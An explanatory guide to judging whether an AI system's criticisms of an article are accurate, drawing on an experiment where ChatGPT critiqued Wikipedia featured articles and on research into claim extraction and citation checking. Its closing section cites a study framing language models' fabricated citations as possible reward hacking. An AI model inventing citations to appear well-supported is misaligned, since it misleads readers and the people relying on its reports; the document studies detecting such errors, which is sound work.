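# How to evaluate whether an AI system's critique of a published article is accurate

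## What does it mean for an AI critique of an article to be accurate?

People give an AI system a published article, such as an encyclopedia entry, news story, research paper or essay, and ask what is wrong with it. The system returns a list of objections. Typically some are right and others are not, but they all tend to be worded with equal confidence. To find out which are right, a second reader has to open the documents that the article and the objections rely on.

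The critic is the AI system that writes the objections, and the critique is everything it writes about the article. Each objection is a criticism, which usually contains several claims, or statements that someone could check separately. The grader is the person or AI system that judges whether the criticisms are right. A verdict is the grader's decision on a claim or criticism, together with the passage the decision is based on. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Tilman Bayer was the grader, ChatGPT was the critic, and the article was Wikipedia's featured article of the day, for a month in late 2025.

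A grader has two sets of sources to deal with, because the article has its references and the critic usually brings others. Opening only one set can produce a wrong verdict. Wikipedia's entry on the Siege of Tunis, an episode in a war between Carthage and its own rebel troops, dated the siege of the last rebel towns to March 237 BC. ChatGPT objected that the ancient historian Polybius gives no month. That is correct about Polybius, but the entry had cited a modern history by Hoyos, which puts the start of the siege at around the beginning of that March. A grader who looked up only the critic's source would have found everything in order and upheld a false criticism. (Hoyos hedges the date and the entry did not. Bayer still ruled for the entry; a stricter grader might have asked for an "about".)

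### Four kinds of statement

Critiques mix statements about the article's wording, the content of a source, the world, and how much an error matters. Checking each kind of statement requires different evidence.

A critique's claims about an article's wording are accurate if they match the version that the critic read. ChatGPT misreported the wording several times. It said that the entry on the skyscraper 70 Pine Street had a blank where the inflation-adjusted building cost should be, but the page displayed the sum correctly. Bayer presumed that OpenAI's software had misread the page's code. ChatGPT also said that a table listed an issue of the magazine *Oriental Stories* under November, when the table had it under December. The version matters because articles change. Wikipedia's entry on the video game *Terraria* gave sales of 64 million copies when ChatGPT read it in October 2025, and 70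 million by the following year.

The evidence for what a source says is the relevant passage, not the source's title, a search snippet or the critic's paraphrase. ChatGPT cited a French-language paper as proof that the first documented sighting of the red-billed quelea, a bird, on the island of Réunion was on 10 November 2002. Bayer reads the paper as claiming only the first photographs of the bird's various breeding plumages there. A second source that ChatGPT cited mentioned a colony on the island in 2001.

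Statements about the world are harder to check, since no one document settles them by definition. The best evidence is often the primary source, the document in which someone first recorded the fact, though sometimes a grader can measure the thing directly. ChatGPT disputed that the archaeological site of Tell es-Sakan lies less than a mile from the sea, but it had calculated the distance to the mouth of a river valley instead of to the nearest shore. A map was enough to reject the criticism. Graders also need the option of marking a criticism inconclusive, because the evidence doesn't always settle the question. The quelea entry gave 2000 as the year the bird was introduced to Réunion, and ChatGPT gave 2002. Several sources date the first nesting to 2001, but the bird may have arrived earlier, so Bayer recorded the criticism as inconclusive. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026),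 a study of how to verify AI-written research reports, likewise labels each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradictory.

How much an error matters is partly a question of fact. A grader can establish how far off a number is, how prominently it appears, and whether a reader would come away believing something false. But how much weight each of these deserves depends on the article's purpose and audience, and competent people disagree about it.

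Two Wikipedia editors, Bayer and Wehwalt, disagreed about whether ChatGPT had found an error in the article on the British fourpence, or groat. The article said that the groat and the silver threepence, which had the same diameter, "could not co-exist". ChatGPT pointed out that both circulated from 1845 to 1855. Bayer thought this a bit nitpicky but accepted it, because the sentence is false if taken literally. Wehwalt replied that there was no error, because the phrase meant that the coins were incompatible, which people took some years to find out, and the source had said much the same. Neither editor disputed the dates, so no further document could have settled the disagreement. Graders would reach more consistent verdicts if they agreed beforehand on how literally to read an article and how small an error to count, but someone still has to choose those standards.

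### Support and truth

A source supports a statement if someone who reads the source has sufficient reason to accept that the statement reports the source's content accurately, whether or not the statement is true.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) turned this idea into a formal test. The test uses a sentence *s*, its context *c* (the surrounding text and a time), and a set of passages *P*. *E(c, s)* is the sentence with its context filled in, so that "it sold 64 million" becomes "*Terraria* had sold 64 million copies by May 2025". The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *E(c, s)*". A sentence can pass the test even if *P* is wrong. Because whoever applies the test chooses the level of confidence, two careful graders can disagree about a loosely worded source without either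 having misread it.

Systems that check citations automatically test whether a source supports a claim. *SEVA* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a study had 500 participants from 12 countries, where the cited source mentions 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The number of participants matches but the number of countries doesn't, so the correct label for the whole claim is "not attributable". The label would be the same if the study had really covered 12 countries and the source had miscounted.

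Wikipedia's entry on the actor Chris Pratt said that *People* magazine had placed him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. ChatGPT objected that *People* names one winner and does not rank the rest. Bayer found that the HuffPost article cited in the entry clearly supported the claim, but after reading the magazine's own coverage he thought ChatGPT was likely correct. The mistake seems to have been HuffPost's. He marked the criticism inconclusive, which is fair because the cited source supported the claim while the magazine's coverage suggested it was false.

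A criticism of a citation can also be right when the cited sentence is true. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact looked at the entry on the Canadian singer Feist in Grokipedia, an AI-generated encyclopedia. The entry states that her father died in May 2021 and cites a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that Vice published in 2017. A 2017 page cannot support a claim about a death in 2021, so a criticism of the citation would be right even if an obituary confirmed the date.

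Huang and colleagues object to the common practice of checking a claim only against its cited source, because the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. This is a good objection when the question is whether an article is true. It has less force when the critic has attacked a citation, because the grader then needs the cited page. So the grader has to work out what the critic is objecting to before looking anything up. Checking "this reference does not contain the figure" requires different documents from checking "this figure is wrong", and the figure may be right even if the reference does not contain it.

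### A worked example: *Terraria*

The *Terraria* entry stated that the game had sold over 64 million copies by May 2025, citing a piece on the gaming site Shacknews and an IGN list of best-selling games. ChatGPT's main criticism was that neither reference supported the figure. It wrote that the Shacknews piece was about a different game, *The Witcher 3*, reaching 60 million sales.

A grader who first checks the article's wording finds the figure and the two references, as ChatGPT reported. ChatGPT was also right that the Shacknews piece is about sales of *The Witcher 3*. That looks like a poor reference for sales of *Terraria*, so a grader who read only the headline would have sided with ChatGPT.

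Bayer read the Shacknews piece and rejected the criticism, because the piece compares *The Witcher 3* with other best-sellers and places it "in the same neighborhood as games like Terraria (64 million)". The figure also passes the 2021 test, since most readers of the piece would affirm the sentence "According to Shacknews, *Terraria* has sold 64 million copies". The quoted words lack the "over" of the Wikipedia sentence, but this doesn't rescue ChatGPT's complaint, which was that the references did not support the figure at all. ChatGPT had said that *neither* reference supported the number, so one supporting reference is enough to refute it, whatever the IGN list contains. A narrower criticism of the IGN list alone would have needed its own check.

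A grader could also have gone wrong by checking the sales figure against other sites. ChatGPT never disputed the 64 million, and it offered a source for the figure, a 16 May 2025 anniversary post by the game's developer, Re-Logic. Its criticism concerned whether the Shacknews piece contains the number Wikipedia cites it for, so other sites could neither confirm nor refute that criticism. For example, KitGuru's report on the same *Witcher 3* milestone gave *Terraria* 65 million, which bears only on how many copies the game had sold.

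An editor might reasonably add the suggested replacement even after rejecting the criticism, because a developer's announcement is closer to a primary source than a passing comparison in a news item. But the post counts "Terrarians" who "have accepted the challenge", and reading that as copies sold takes a small inference. The Shacknews sentence doesn't require that inference because it appears in a piece about sales.

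ChatGPT's second, optional criticism was that the entry's summary box listed Whitney Spinks as producer, while the official credits list her as executive producer. Bayer agreed that the titles differ in meaning. But under Wikipedia's instructions for that box, editors should leave out executive producers, and the credits page ChatGPT cited covers only the Windows version of the game, so he judged the criticism inconclusive.

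### How a critique can fail

The criticisms about *Terraria*, the blank cost line at 70 Pine Street, and the distance at Tell es-Sakan were all false alarms, meaning they objected to something that was not wrong in the way alleged. They came from different mistakes (a source not read closely enough, a page misread by software, a measurement to the wrong point), and a grader who expects only one kind will miss the others.

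A critic can also reach a correct conclusion through partly wrong reasoning. Wikipedia's entry on John Bullock Clark, a member of the Confederate Congress, gave his term in its House of Representatives as 10 June 1864 to 10 May 1865. ChatGPT argued that the term should end on 18 March 1865, when that Congress adjourned for good, and Bayer made the change. The body of the entry already gave the March date. But ChatGPT had also written that Clark served only in the second of the Congress's two sessions. Bayer could find no basis for this, and another editor quoted a book that described Clark as the only Missourian to attend the first. The new end date is still correct because the adjournment alone establishes it. A grader who checked only the conclusion would have credited the critic with partly wrong reasoning, while rejecting the criticism because of the false claim would have left a real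 error in the entry.

The same premise led ChatGPT to wrongly propose moving the start of Clark's term to November 1864, when the second session opened. An editor who accepted the whole criticism would have replaced one false date with another. A proposed correction therefore needs to be judged separately from the claim that the article contains an error. Corrections written by people need the same check. In the fourpence case, Bayer found that ChatGPT's source did not support the wording ChatGPT suggested, so he wrote his own, and Wehwalt then complained that the new sentence expressed a doubt absent from the source.

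A criticism can get the facts right but exaggerate their importance. According to the entry on Bach's cantata BWV 79, Bach reused "most of the music" in two short masses. ChatGPT called this a clear error because he reused three of the six movements. The criticism was correct, and Bayer changed the sentence, but he thought the point was a bit nitpicky. A grader who records only "right" or "wrong" can't show that a criticism is correct but makes too much of a minor error.

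The last way a critique can fail is by missing an error. Checking the criticisms won't reveal this, so someone has to examine the article independently. There is reason to expect such errors. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* estimates, from a random sample, that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. If they were spread evenly, an entry with a hundred facts would contain about three, although the false statement in each pair may be in the other entry. Errors that contradict nothing else in Wikipedia would add to that number. In his experiment, Bayer asked ChatGPT to find at least one error, so an answer with a single correct criticism did what he asked but told him very little about the rest of the page.

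## How is a critique split into claims that can be checked?

When a criticism contains several claims, a single verdict can hide mistakes in some of them. ChatGPT objected that Wikipedia's entry on redshift (the stretching of light from distant galaxies) listed out-of-date distance records. It named a quasar that set the distance record for quasars in 2021, and two galaxies that are much farther away. Bayer agreed that several records needed updating, but he wasn't yet sure that ChatGPT had the replacements entirely right. His verdict was "Agree", so an editor who read only the verdict might copy the replacements into the entry.

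Evaluators can check a criticism by splitting it into parts and grading each one. Most criticisms of an article have four parts, any of which can be wrong: "the article says X", "source S says Y", "so X is wrong", and "it should read Z".

ChatGPT flagged the hyphen as missing from the title in the summary box of the entry on Illinois Public Access Opinion 16-006, a legal document. The hyphen was there, so the claim about what the article said is false and the rest of the criticism does not apply.

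The inference can also be wrong when the critique has both the article's text and the outside facts right. The redshift entry dated the observations that revealed the universe's accelerating expansion to "beginning in 1988", and ChatGPT replied that the year should be 1998, when the results came out. But the sentence was about when the work began, and according to a source cited in the entry, one of the two research teams started in 1988. Critics often imply "so X is wrong" without writing it down, which makes it easy to leave off the list. It needs its own line because a grader can confirm what the article and the source each contain and still not know whether they conflict.

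Sometimes a critique's factual claim is right but its proposed correction fails. ChatGPT was right that Old Trafford, Manchester United's football ground, lies outside the city of Manchester. But it then proposed relabelling a field in the entry's summary box from "City" to "Borough", which the box's template doesn't allow.

Not every criticism has all four parts. For example, the entry on Ulfcytel, an Anglo-Saxon military leader, converted 5 miles into 10 kilometres, and a grader can find the mistake with just a calculator.

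### The quelea's arrival on Réunion

Bayer's verdict of "inconclusive" is fair for ChatGPT's criticism of the quelea date as a whole, but the parts of that criticism deserve different verdicts. ChatGPT cited the French paper on breeding plumage to dispute the entry's date of 2000. It also noted that local biodiversity sheets give only the "early 2000s", and it proposed the wording "first recorded on Réunion in 2002".

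| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The entry gives 2000 as the year of introduction | It does | Right |
| The cited paper shows that the first sighting on the island was in November 2002 | The abstract reports "the first flocks" on that date, which may mean the first of that season | Wrong |
| The year 2000 is wrong | Several sources put the first nesting in 2001, but the birds may have arrived earlier | Inconclusive |
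| The entry should read "first recorded on Réunion in 2002" | Observers had already reported a colony in 2001 | Wrong |

The verdict on the paper is the most debatable, because someone who had only the abstract might well think that it puts the first sighting in November 2002. ChatGPT's date is wrong whatever the paper was meant to say, because one of the records that Bayer quotes describes about twenty nests on the west coast in May 2001.

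The evidence for an introduction in 2000 is mixed. Birds that were nesting by May 2001 had presumably been on the island for a while, which makes 2000 quite plausible. But the entry's history gives some reason to distrust the year. An editor first wrote, without a source, that the introduction happened "in 2000-s", perhaps meaning the decade. Another editor took this for a typo and changed it to "in 2000". Much later, someone added a citation for the whole section, but it is unclear whether they checked the date against it.

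An editor who saw only "inconclusive" might think 2002 could still be the right date. The separate verdicts rule out 2002 but leave open whether the existing date needs changing.

Other criticisms in the same ChatGPT answer divide differently. For example, the entry spelled the Latin name of buckwheat *Phagopyrum esculentum*, and ChatGPT pointed out that the genus is *Fagopyrum*. Bayer agreed that ChatGPT's spelling is more common and thought someone should change the entry for consistency. But he denied that the entry's spelling was strictly an error, because the source it cited used the same one. He therefore accepted every part of the criticism except the conclusion that the spelling was wrong. One could disagree with him, since a reader who looks up the plant will want the standard name, but splitting the criticism confines the disagreement to that one claim.

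### How small should a claim be?

The claim about the French paper could be divided again, into what the abstract reports and when people first saw the bird. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that such division has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into a claim about each state, but it can be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and eventually "California exists". Metropolitansky and Larson also cite earlier studies in which using atomic claims, meaning claims too small to divide further, did not consistently improve fact-checking.

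Splitting a critique into small claims shows where a mistake is. If a sentence contains one false detail and several true ones, a single verdict of "right" or "wrong" misjudges part of it. But grading whole sentences, as Huang and colleagues do with research reports, keeps the words a grader needs to understand what each statement is about, and requires fewer verdicts.

A small claim can easily lose the words that limit its meaning. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence describes a podcast episode on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim reads "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker who found him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare would mark the claim false, although that evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence. ChatGPT's quelea criticism could be distorted in the same way. Without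 "on Réunion", its statement about the first documented observations would be wrong by centuries, because Linnaeus named the species in 1758.

Sometimes the missing context is a definition. Wikipedia's entry on Nizaa, an African language, called it the only Bantoid language that allows several suffixes on one verb. ChatGPT's critique was that Bantu languages do this routinely and that Bantu is a branch of Bantoid. Bayer changed the entry, but he found that its source had defined "Bantoid" differently from Wikipedia. The claim that Bantu is a branch of Bantoid therefore needs the words "as Wikipedia uses the term" before anyone can grade it.

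Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing whether missing context changes the verdict on a claim. They compare the extracted claim, *C*, with *C*max, a version that includes as much context as possible and can be true only if *C* is also true. The tester searches for evidence on each claim separately and judges each using only the results of its own search. The omission is harmful if one claim is judged "supported" and the other isn't, or if both are supported but the evidence found for *C* doesn't support *C*max. For instance, "Miller has been described as an architect" could pass on evidence about a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy.

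They ran this test on claims from four extraction methods. When they used Google as the search engine, the verdicts on *C* and *C*max disagreed for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the method. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since two searches can return different pages for reasons other than context. Even so, the figures suggest that a grader who sees only the extracted claims will misjudge a fair number of them for reasons unrelated to the critic.

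A simple compromise for critiques of articles is to give a verdict on each small claim while showing the grader the whole criticism. It seems sensible to split a claim only where its parts could plausibly receive different verdicts. For example, a claim that California and New York both have a ban would be split into one claim per state, but "California exists" would not become a separate claim.

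### Claimify

Splitting by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it. Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify for checking long chatbot answers. It takes a question and its answer, splits the answer into sentences, and gives each sentence and some of its neighbours to a language model, which processes the sentence in three stages.

1. **Selection.** The model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It drops sentences that don't, and rewrites mixed ones to keep only the verifiable part.
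2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for words with an unclear reference ("they", "the policy", "next year") and for grammar that allows two readings. It then judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the context. If they would, it rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit. If they wouldn't, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
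3. **Decomposition.** The model divides what is left into claims that make sense alone, putting context that it inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The brackets show a grader which words came from the model's reading of the context and so deserve more suspicion.

In a test on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, 99% of the claims Claimify extracted followed from the original text, and they captured 87.6% of the separate pieces of verifiable information in the sentences. With VeriScore, an older method, 99.2% of the claims followed from the text, but they captured only 56.1% of the information, so a list of claims can be almost entirely faithful and still omit nearly half of the verifiable information. GPT-4o both extracted the claims and scored them, although the researchers checked a sample of 80 sentences by hand and agreed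 with 97% of the labels for what the claims covered.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well miss fewer claims by accident. But Claimify also leaves some content out by design, which is a problem when the text is a critique. Metropolitansky and Larson class recommendations as unverifiable, so Claimify would probably discard the instruction "Change to 'first recorded on Réunion in 2002'" at the selection stage, even though it contains one of the clearest mistakes in the critique. Someone adapting the method would first have to turn proposed corrections into statements.

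A grader should keep ambiguous criticisms on the list and mark them "unclear", because a critic that writes many of them is less useful to an editor. Discarding them would reward the critic for vagueness. A fact-checker can reasonably discard ambiguous sentences to avoid checking something the writer never meant.

### The EnGRICH rules

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.5 to split critiques into claims. The critiques compare two chatbot answers and explain which is better, so the splitting instructions need some adapting for articles, but they are much stricter about leaving things out.

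The extracting model may use only what the critique contains. It has to preserve each claim's qualifications and level of detail, whether it is praise or criticism, and which answer it is about. It may not correct the critic's mistakes, supply missing evidence, or remove weak claims, so unsupported assertions and vague praise stay in. It splits a compound claim if the parts are independent, but keeps a comparison together if it expresses a single criterion. There is no target number of claims. Each claim comes with a verbatim excerpt from the critique. The model's input leaves out which system wrote the critique and what human reviewers thought of the two answers.

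ChatGPT's criticism of the entry on an 1858 mass poisoning in Bradford shows why a claim's qualifications matter. According to the entry, a man went on an errand to a druggist in Shipley, five miles away. ChatGPT objected that Shipley is only about three miles from central Bradford in a straight line, but conceded that it is about five by road today. Bayer made the change. If an extractor kept only "Shipley is about three miles from Bradford", the criticism would look stronger than it was, because the man would have travelled by road.

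Length limits make such losses more likely. The extraction prompt in *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) requires every claim to have fewer than 15 words. "The first documented observations of the red-billed quelea on Réunion are from 10 November 2002" has exactly 15, so a model that follows the rule has to shorten it. The model might drop "documented", but that word matters because the birds may have arrived before anyone documented them.

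The verbatim excerpts make the extraction easy to audit, because a program can confirm that each excerpt occurs in the critique and a person can then compare each claim with its excerpt. A grader can combine the ban on additions with Claimify's bracketed context, though the two seem to conflict, by putting added context, such as "[on Réunion]", in brackets and keeping the excerpt next to the claim.

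Two of Li and colleagues' rules don't work well for critiques of articles. The first excludes standalone verdicts, which in their setting are statements of which answer won. In an article critique, a verdict such as "the introduction year is wrong" has to stay, because it is what the grader is trying to assess. The second rule keeps every repetition of a claim, which works for them because they match each extracted claim to at most one point made by a human reviewer, so repeating a good point gets no extra credit and makes the list longer. Without such matching, a critic that made one correct point three times would get credit for three. A grader of article critiques should list the point once, with all its excerpts.

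### Hedges, asides and claims of absence

Critics often hedge their claims. ChatGPT described the elevator count in the entry on 70 Pine Street as "likely off" and "worth double-checking", because a database of tall buildings gave 18 and the entry gave 24. The entry had cited that same database for its 24. The extracted claim should keep the "likely", and the grader should judge the elevator count separately from how confident the critic sounded. Otherwise a hedged mistake counts the same as a confident one, and nobody can later check whether the critic hedged more when it was more likely to be wrong.

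A conditional criticism should stay a single claim. The Wikipedia entry on No Doubt's album *Tragic Kingdom* dated one single's release to June 1997. ChatGPT noted that American radio stations had received the song in August 1996, and that the date should change *if* the section was meant to list first releases. The condition was false, because Wikipedia's instructions for that section exclude singles supplied only to radio stations. Bayer marked the remark "Not Applicable". Splitting the criticism in two would produce the false claim that the section lists first releases, which ChatGPT never made.

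Remarks that the critic itself calls optional belong in the record, with a label so that a grader can count them separately. In Bayer's table, ChatGPT presented six remarks as optional, minor or merely likely. Bayer agreed with four of them, including the elevator count, rejected one, and found the remark about the single not applicable. Six remarks are too few to generalise from.

Claims of absence need a note of where the critic is claiming that nothing exists. The *Terraria* complaint that neither reference supported the sales figure covered only two documents, so a grader could settle it either way by reading both in full. Compare ChatGPT's objection to a caption in the entry on *Oriental Stories*, which described the magazine's cover lettering as "wonton font". ChatGPT wrote that there was "no evidence" that the magazine had used a typeface of that name. No search can confirm this, because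 the evidence might be in a document that the grader never opened. The most a grader can record is which documents they searched and that they found nothing. (Bayer rejected the criticism for another reason, which was that he didn't read the caption as naming a specific font.)

### What happens when claims go missing

Graders usually work from the list of claims, so they can't tell what the splitter left out. Suppose a critique contains ten claims, of which six are right. If the splitter loses two of the wrong ones, the critic appears to be right 75% of the time instead of 60%. Losing claims at random would do less damage, because on average the percentage wouldn't change. But splitters tend to lose particular kinds of claims. One that discards instructions will lose proposed corrections, and one that discards ambiguous statements will lose the vaguest criticisms. The bias can also make the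 critic look worse. A splitter that ignored optional remarks would have left out four of ChatGPT's points that Bayer thought were correct.

Splitting too finely also distorts the numbers. Critics usually quote the article correctly, so a separate claim that "the article says X" is often easy to get right. Adding "Réunion is an island" to the quelea table would raise ChatGPT's score from one right in four to two in five without making the criticism any better. The number of claims also depends heavily on the method. From the same Copilot answers, in the sample that Metropolitansky and Larson checked for faithfulness, VeriScore produced 7,420 claims and a method called DnD produced 27,717, so a percentage of claims means little unless the reader knows how the critique was split.

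When excerpts are verbatim, the grader can easily check for omissions by highlighting each one in the original critique and reading whatever remains unhighlighted. The quelea table above fails this check because it leaves out ChatGPT's remark that local biodiversity sheets give only the "early 2000s". That remark is half right, since the sheet ChatGPT cited puts the first report of the bird at the very start of the 2000s but also dates the first colony to 2001.

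## How is a claim checked against its sources?

Once a grader has a list of claims, they check each one against its source documents. The steps below follow a fixed order because many criticisms fail an early step, and the grader can then skip the rest.

1. Find the version of the article that the critic read, and keep a permanent link or a saved copy.
2. Confirm that the article states what the criticism attributes to it, footnotes included.
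3. Open the source that the article cites and find the passage behind the disputed sentence.
4. Open the critic's source and find the relevant passage there too.
5. If the two passages conflict, go to the primary source.
6. Record the verdict together with the deciding passage and its location, such as a page number.

Wikipedia's entry on the historian Jozo Tomasevich stated that Pelješac, a peninsula in Croatia, "did not have any roads until 1946". ChatGPT called this false because work on a road there began under French rule in the early 1800s, and it cited the tourist board of Ston, a local town. A tourist board's word might not be enough to overrule the entry, but Bayer also checked the source that the entry cited. According to that source, the peninsula had no roads "for vehicular traffic" before 1946, although the French had built primitive ones for pack animals. The entry had omitted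 that qualification. Because the two sources agree, Bayer did not need to look for a primary source.

A record of this check could look as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Article version | Permanent link to the entry as of 15 October 2025 |
| Claim | Pelješac had roads before 1946 |
| Article's wording | The peninsula "did not have any roads until 1946" |
| Article's source | No roads "for vehicular traffic" until 1946; earlier French roads took "pack animals only" |
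| Critic's source | Ston tourist board: a road begun in the early 1800s |
| Verdict | Correct |
| Importance | Minor |

Bayer quotes the deciding passage but gives no page number, so anyone checking his verdict would have to search the source for it.

ChatGPT usually attaches a few links to each criticism and ends with a longer list, often of more than 50 entries, of everything it seems to have consulted. The grader should first open the links attached to the claim, then check where those pages got their facts. For John Bullock Clark's dates, ChatGPT cited only other Wikipedia pages, and Bayer suspects that it misread a symbol in a list of members on one of them. Two editors who discussed his experiment worried about circularity, since some websites copy facts from Wikipedia, including errors. Agreement with such a page is therefore not evidence that a fact is correct.

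A criticism can still be correct when one of its sources is weak. Another editor complained that ChatGPT's criticism of the redshift entry relied on a preprint that no journal had published for one of its record-breaking galaxies. Bayer replied that the entry was wrong anyway, because it called a quasar the most distant known, while Wikipedia's own page on that quasar ranks it third.

Primary sources are best for settling who did something and when. The entry on the African striped weasel dated one of the animal's scientific names to 1869, and ChatGPT replied that the name goes back to 1865. The database ChatGPT cited links to the 1865 journal page, so a grader can see the name in print. But a critic can misuse a primary source. ChatGPT consulted the official German notice of an award to the archaeologist Georg Karo and objected to the English name in his entry, "Knight Commander's Cross",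 because the German title means something closer to "Grand Cross of Merit with Star". The notice was good evidence of which award Karo received, but it couldn't establish the award's English name. The German government's own English name for the award is the one in the entry.

### Reading the same page as the critic

A grader needs the version of the article that the AI system read, because articles change, sometimes within hours. ChatGPT flagged the city name "Bustington" in a photo caption in Wikipedia's entry on U.S. Route 34 in Iowa. A vandal had changed it from "Burlington". A grader who opened the live page after the caption was fixed wouldn't find the word and might conclude that ChatGPT had invented it. Bayer avoided this problem by giving a permanent link to the version of each entry he tested. News sites rarely publish their edit history, so the grader has to save a copy of a news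 article when the AI system reads it.

Even with the right version, the critic and the grader may see different text. ChatGPT reported two faults in Wikipedia entries that weren't on the page. It said that the weasel entry left blanks where it should translate two Latin words, and that the entry on *Tragic Kingdom* had a double comma in its list of genres. Wikipedia's editors had put the translations and the genre "ska punk" inside templates (short codes that control formatting), and OpenAI's software had apparently dropped whatever the templates contained. Bayer worked this out by comparing the source code with the page readers see. When a critic reports that something is blank or missing, it helps to check the source code at that spot.

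A grader who searches only the visible text can also reject a correct criticism, because some of a page's text is not displayed on the screen. ChatGPT objected that Wikipedia's entry on Licancabur, a volcano on the border of Bolivia and Chile, placed it in Bolivia. That statement was neither in the visible text nor in the entry's source code. Wikipedia's software had generated it as a map description for screen readers, which read text aloud to blind users.

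Both the AI system and the person checking its critique can easily miss a footnote. The entry on the Illinois Public Access Opinion listed the state's attorney general, Lisa Madigan, as the opinion's writer, and ChatGPT pointed out that her counsel, Michael Luke, had signed it. This was true, but a footnote in the entry already explained that he signed on her behalf.

### What the verdicts mean

Three verdicts are enough for most claims. A claim is correct if the documents establish it and incorrect if they contradict it. It is undecidable from the available sources if the grader has looked where the answer should be and found that the documents don't address the claim, conflict with each other, or can't be accessed.

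Bayer marked a criticism "Implemented" if he agreed with it and changed the entry, and "Agree" if he agreed but left the entry alone. For example, the Wikipedia entry on "Deer Lady", a television episode, gave 2023 as the year of an award that the Art Directors Guild presented in 2024. ChatGPT was right about the date, and the source cited in the entry also gave 2024. But Wikipedia has long dated such awards by the year of the work, so correcting one entry would have made it inconsistent with many others. Someone who counted only the edits would miss this factually correct criticism.

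His label "Inconclusive" covers several situations. There wasn't enough evidence to settle the question about the quelea's arrival on Réunion. The Illinois opinion clearly showed who had signed it and for whom, but "writer" could mean either the official who issues an opinion or the lawyer who signs it. It seems better to keep "undecidable" for gaps in the evidence, and to record the Illinois criticism as correct about the signature, with a note that the rest depends on what "writer" means. Otherwise a later reader may search for more evidence, even though no document can settle that question.

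An error's seriousness should be rated separately from its type. *Citation Inaccuracies in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Nakken, Aquilino and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in one classification, numbered from 1 to 5. Class 4, which counts as a major error, includes both references that do not contain the stated fact and references with the wrong number. A misnumbered reference is a nuisance, but it may not leave anyone with a false belief about surgery. When two classes seemed to fit, the reviewers chose the more severe one, which raises the count of serious errors.

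With separate scales for correctness and importance, a grader can mark a complaint about a misnumbered reference as correct and minor. The grader should judge correctness first, because someone who has already decided a point is trivial may be tempted to call it wrong. A rough scale of importance is probably enough, such as whether the error misleads readers about nothing, about a detail, or about something central to the article. An error about the roads of Pelješac concerns a detail in a historian's biography, but it would matter more in an article about the peninsula.

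### Existence, fidelity and applicability

Steps 3 and 4 each involve three separate questions about a source. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets them out in a benchmark for AI-written research reports on Chinese law. Existence is whether the cited law or case can be found. Fidelity is whether the report describes it accurately, including its conditions and exceptions. Applicability is whether it supports the statement that cites it.

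The benchmark's examples of these failures vary widely. In one, a report cited an official-sounding "Public Data Management Regulation" that the checking system could not find.

Another report cited a real appeal judgment about a family's property as treating the transfer of a land-use right as a gift contract. The case was a "gift contract dispute", and one party argued that the transfer was a gift, but the court rejected that argument. Checking only that the case exists would not have revealed that the court decided the opposite of the report's claim.

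In the example of failed applicability, a report claimed that a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement is exempt from the ordinary right to take back a gift. It cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law, which lets donors revoke a gift before the property changes hands, unless the gift is notarised or serves the public interest or a moral obligation. The article is real, and the report's main fault was citing it for a claim it doesn't support, rather than misquoting it. Article 186 doesn't mention divorce, and read alone it suggests that the donor could revoke such a gift before the transfer.

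Li and colleagues give each citation a score between 0 and 1 on each test and multiply the three:

citation score = *E* × *F* × *A*

The overall score is the product of three scores, for existence, fidelity and applicability. A law in force scores 1 for existence, an expired law scores 0.5, and a source that doesn't exist scores 0, which makes the overall score 0. Leaving out a key condition halves the fidelity score, but leaving out a minor point doesn't lower it. Stretching a source beyond what it supports halves the applicability score. A report that cites a law in force but omits a key condition and overextends the rule gets 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

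One of their rules would be risky for grading critiques. When the system lacks the material to judge fidelity or applicability, it gives that criterion a 1 so that missing information brings no extra penalty. A real source that nobody could read would therefore get full marks. The grader should record "undecidable" instead.

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest test to agree on, but often the least informative. When two legal experts checked the same citations to laws, they agreed about existence in all 257 cases. They chose the same label for fidelity in 80% of 137 cases and for applicability in 88% of 204. The experts followed a protocol that one of them had helped to write, so the figures show that people can apply the tests consistently, but not that their answers are legally right.

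Li and colleagues also measured what the two harder tests add. They had a language model revise reports from one AI system, using either a list of citations that failed the existence test or the results of all three tests. The average score rose from 0.74 to 0.81 with the existence results alone, and to 0.89 with the full results. After the existence-only revision, the remaining court cases scored slightly worse on fidelity and applicability than before. Some of the gain from the full results is expected because the same checking system supplied both the feedback and the final scores. The revised reports also cited 74 court cases instead of 146, so part of the improvement came from citing less.

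### Why looking up a citation is not enough

A program can automate the existence test by searching for each citation in a database, but its results may be unreliable. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built such a program to study citations that language models had produced in answers about law, medicine and academic research. The program searched four indexes of scholarly and medical papers and one of American court opinions, then labelled each citation real, fabricated or unverifiable. Naboulsi labelled 50 citations from a pilot run by hand, without seeing the program's results, and the program's labels matched for only 46% of them.

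An empty search result can mean either that the work does not exist or that the database does not cover it. Academic indexes hold no American case law, for instance, so a search of them finds neither real court opinions nor invented ones. Only six of the 50 citations in the sample were fabricated, so at least 21 of the program's 27 mistakes involved real works. The program also could not determine whether a real work supported the claim attached to it.

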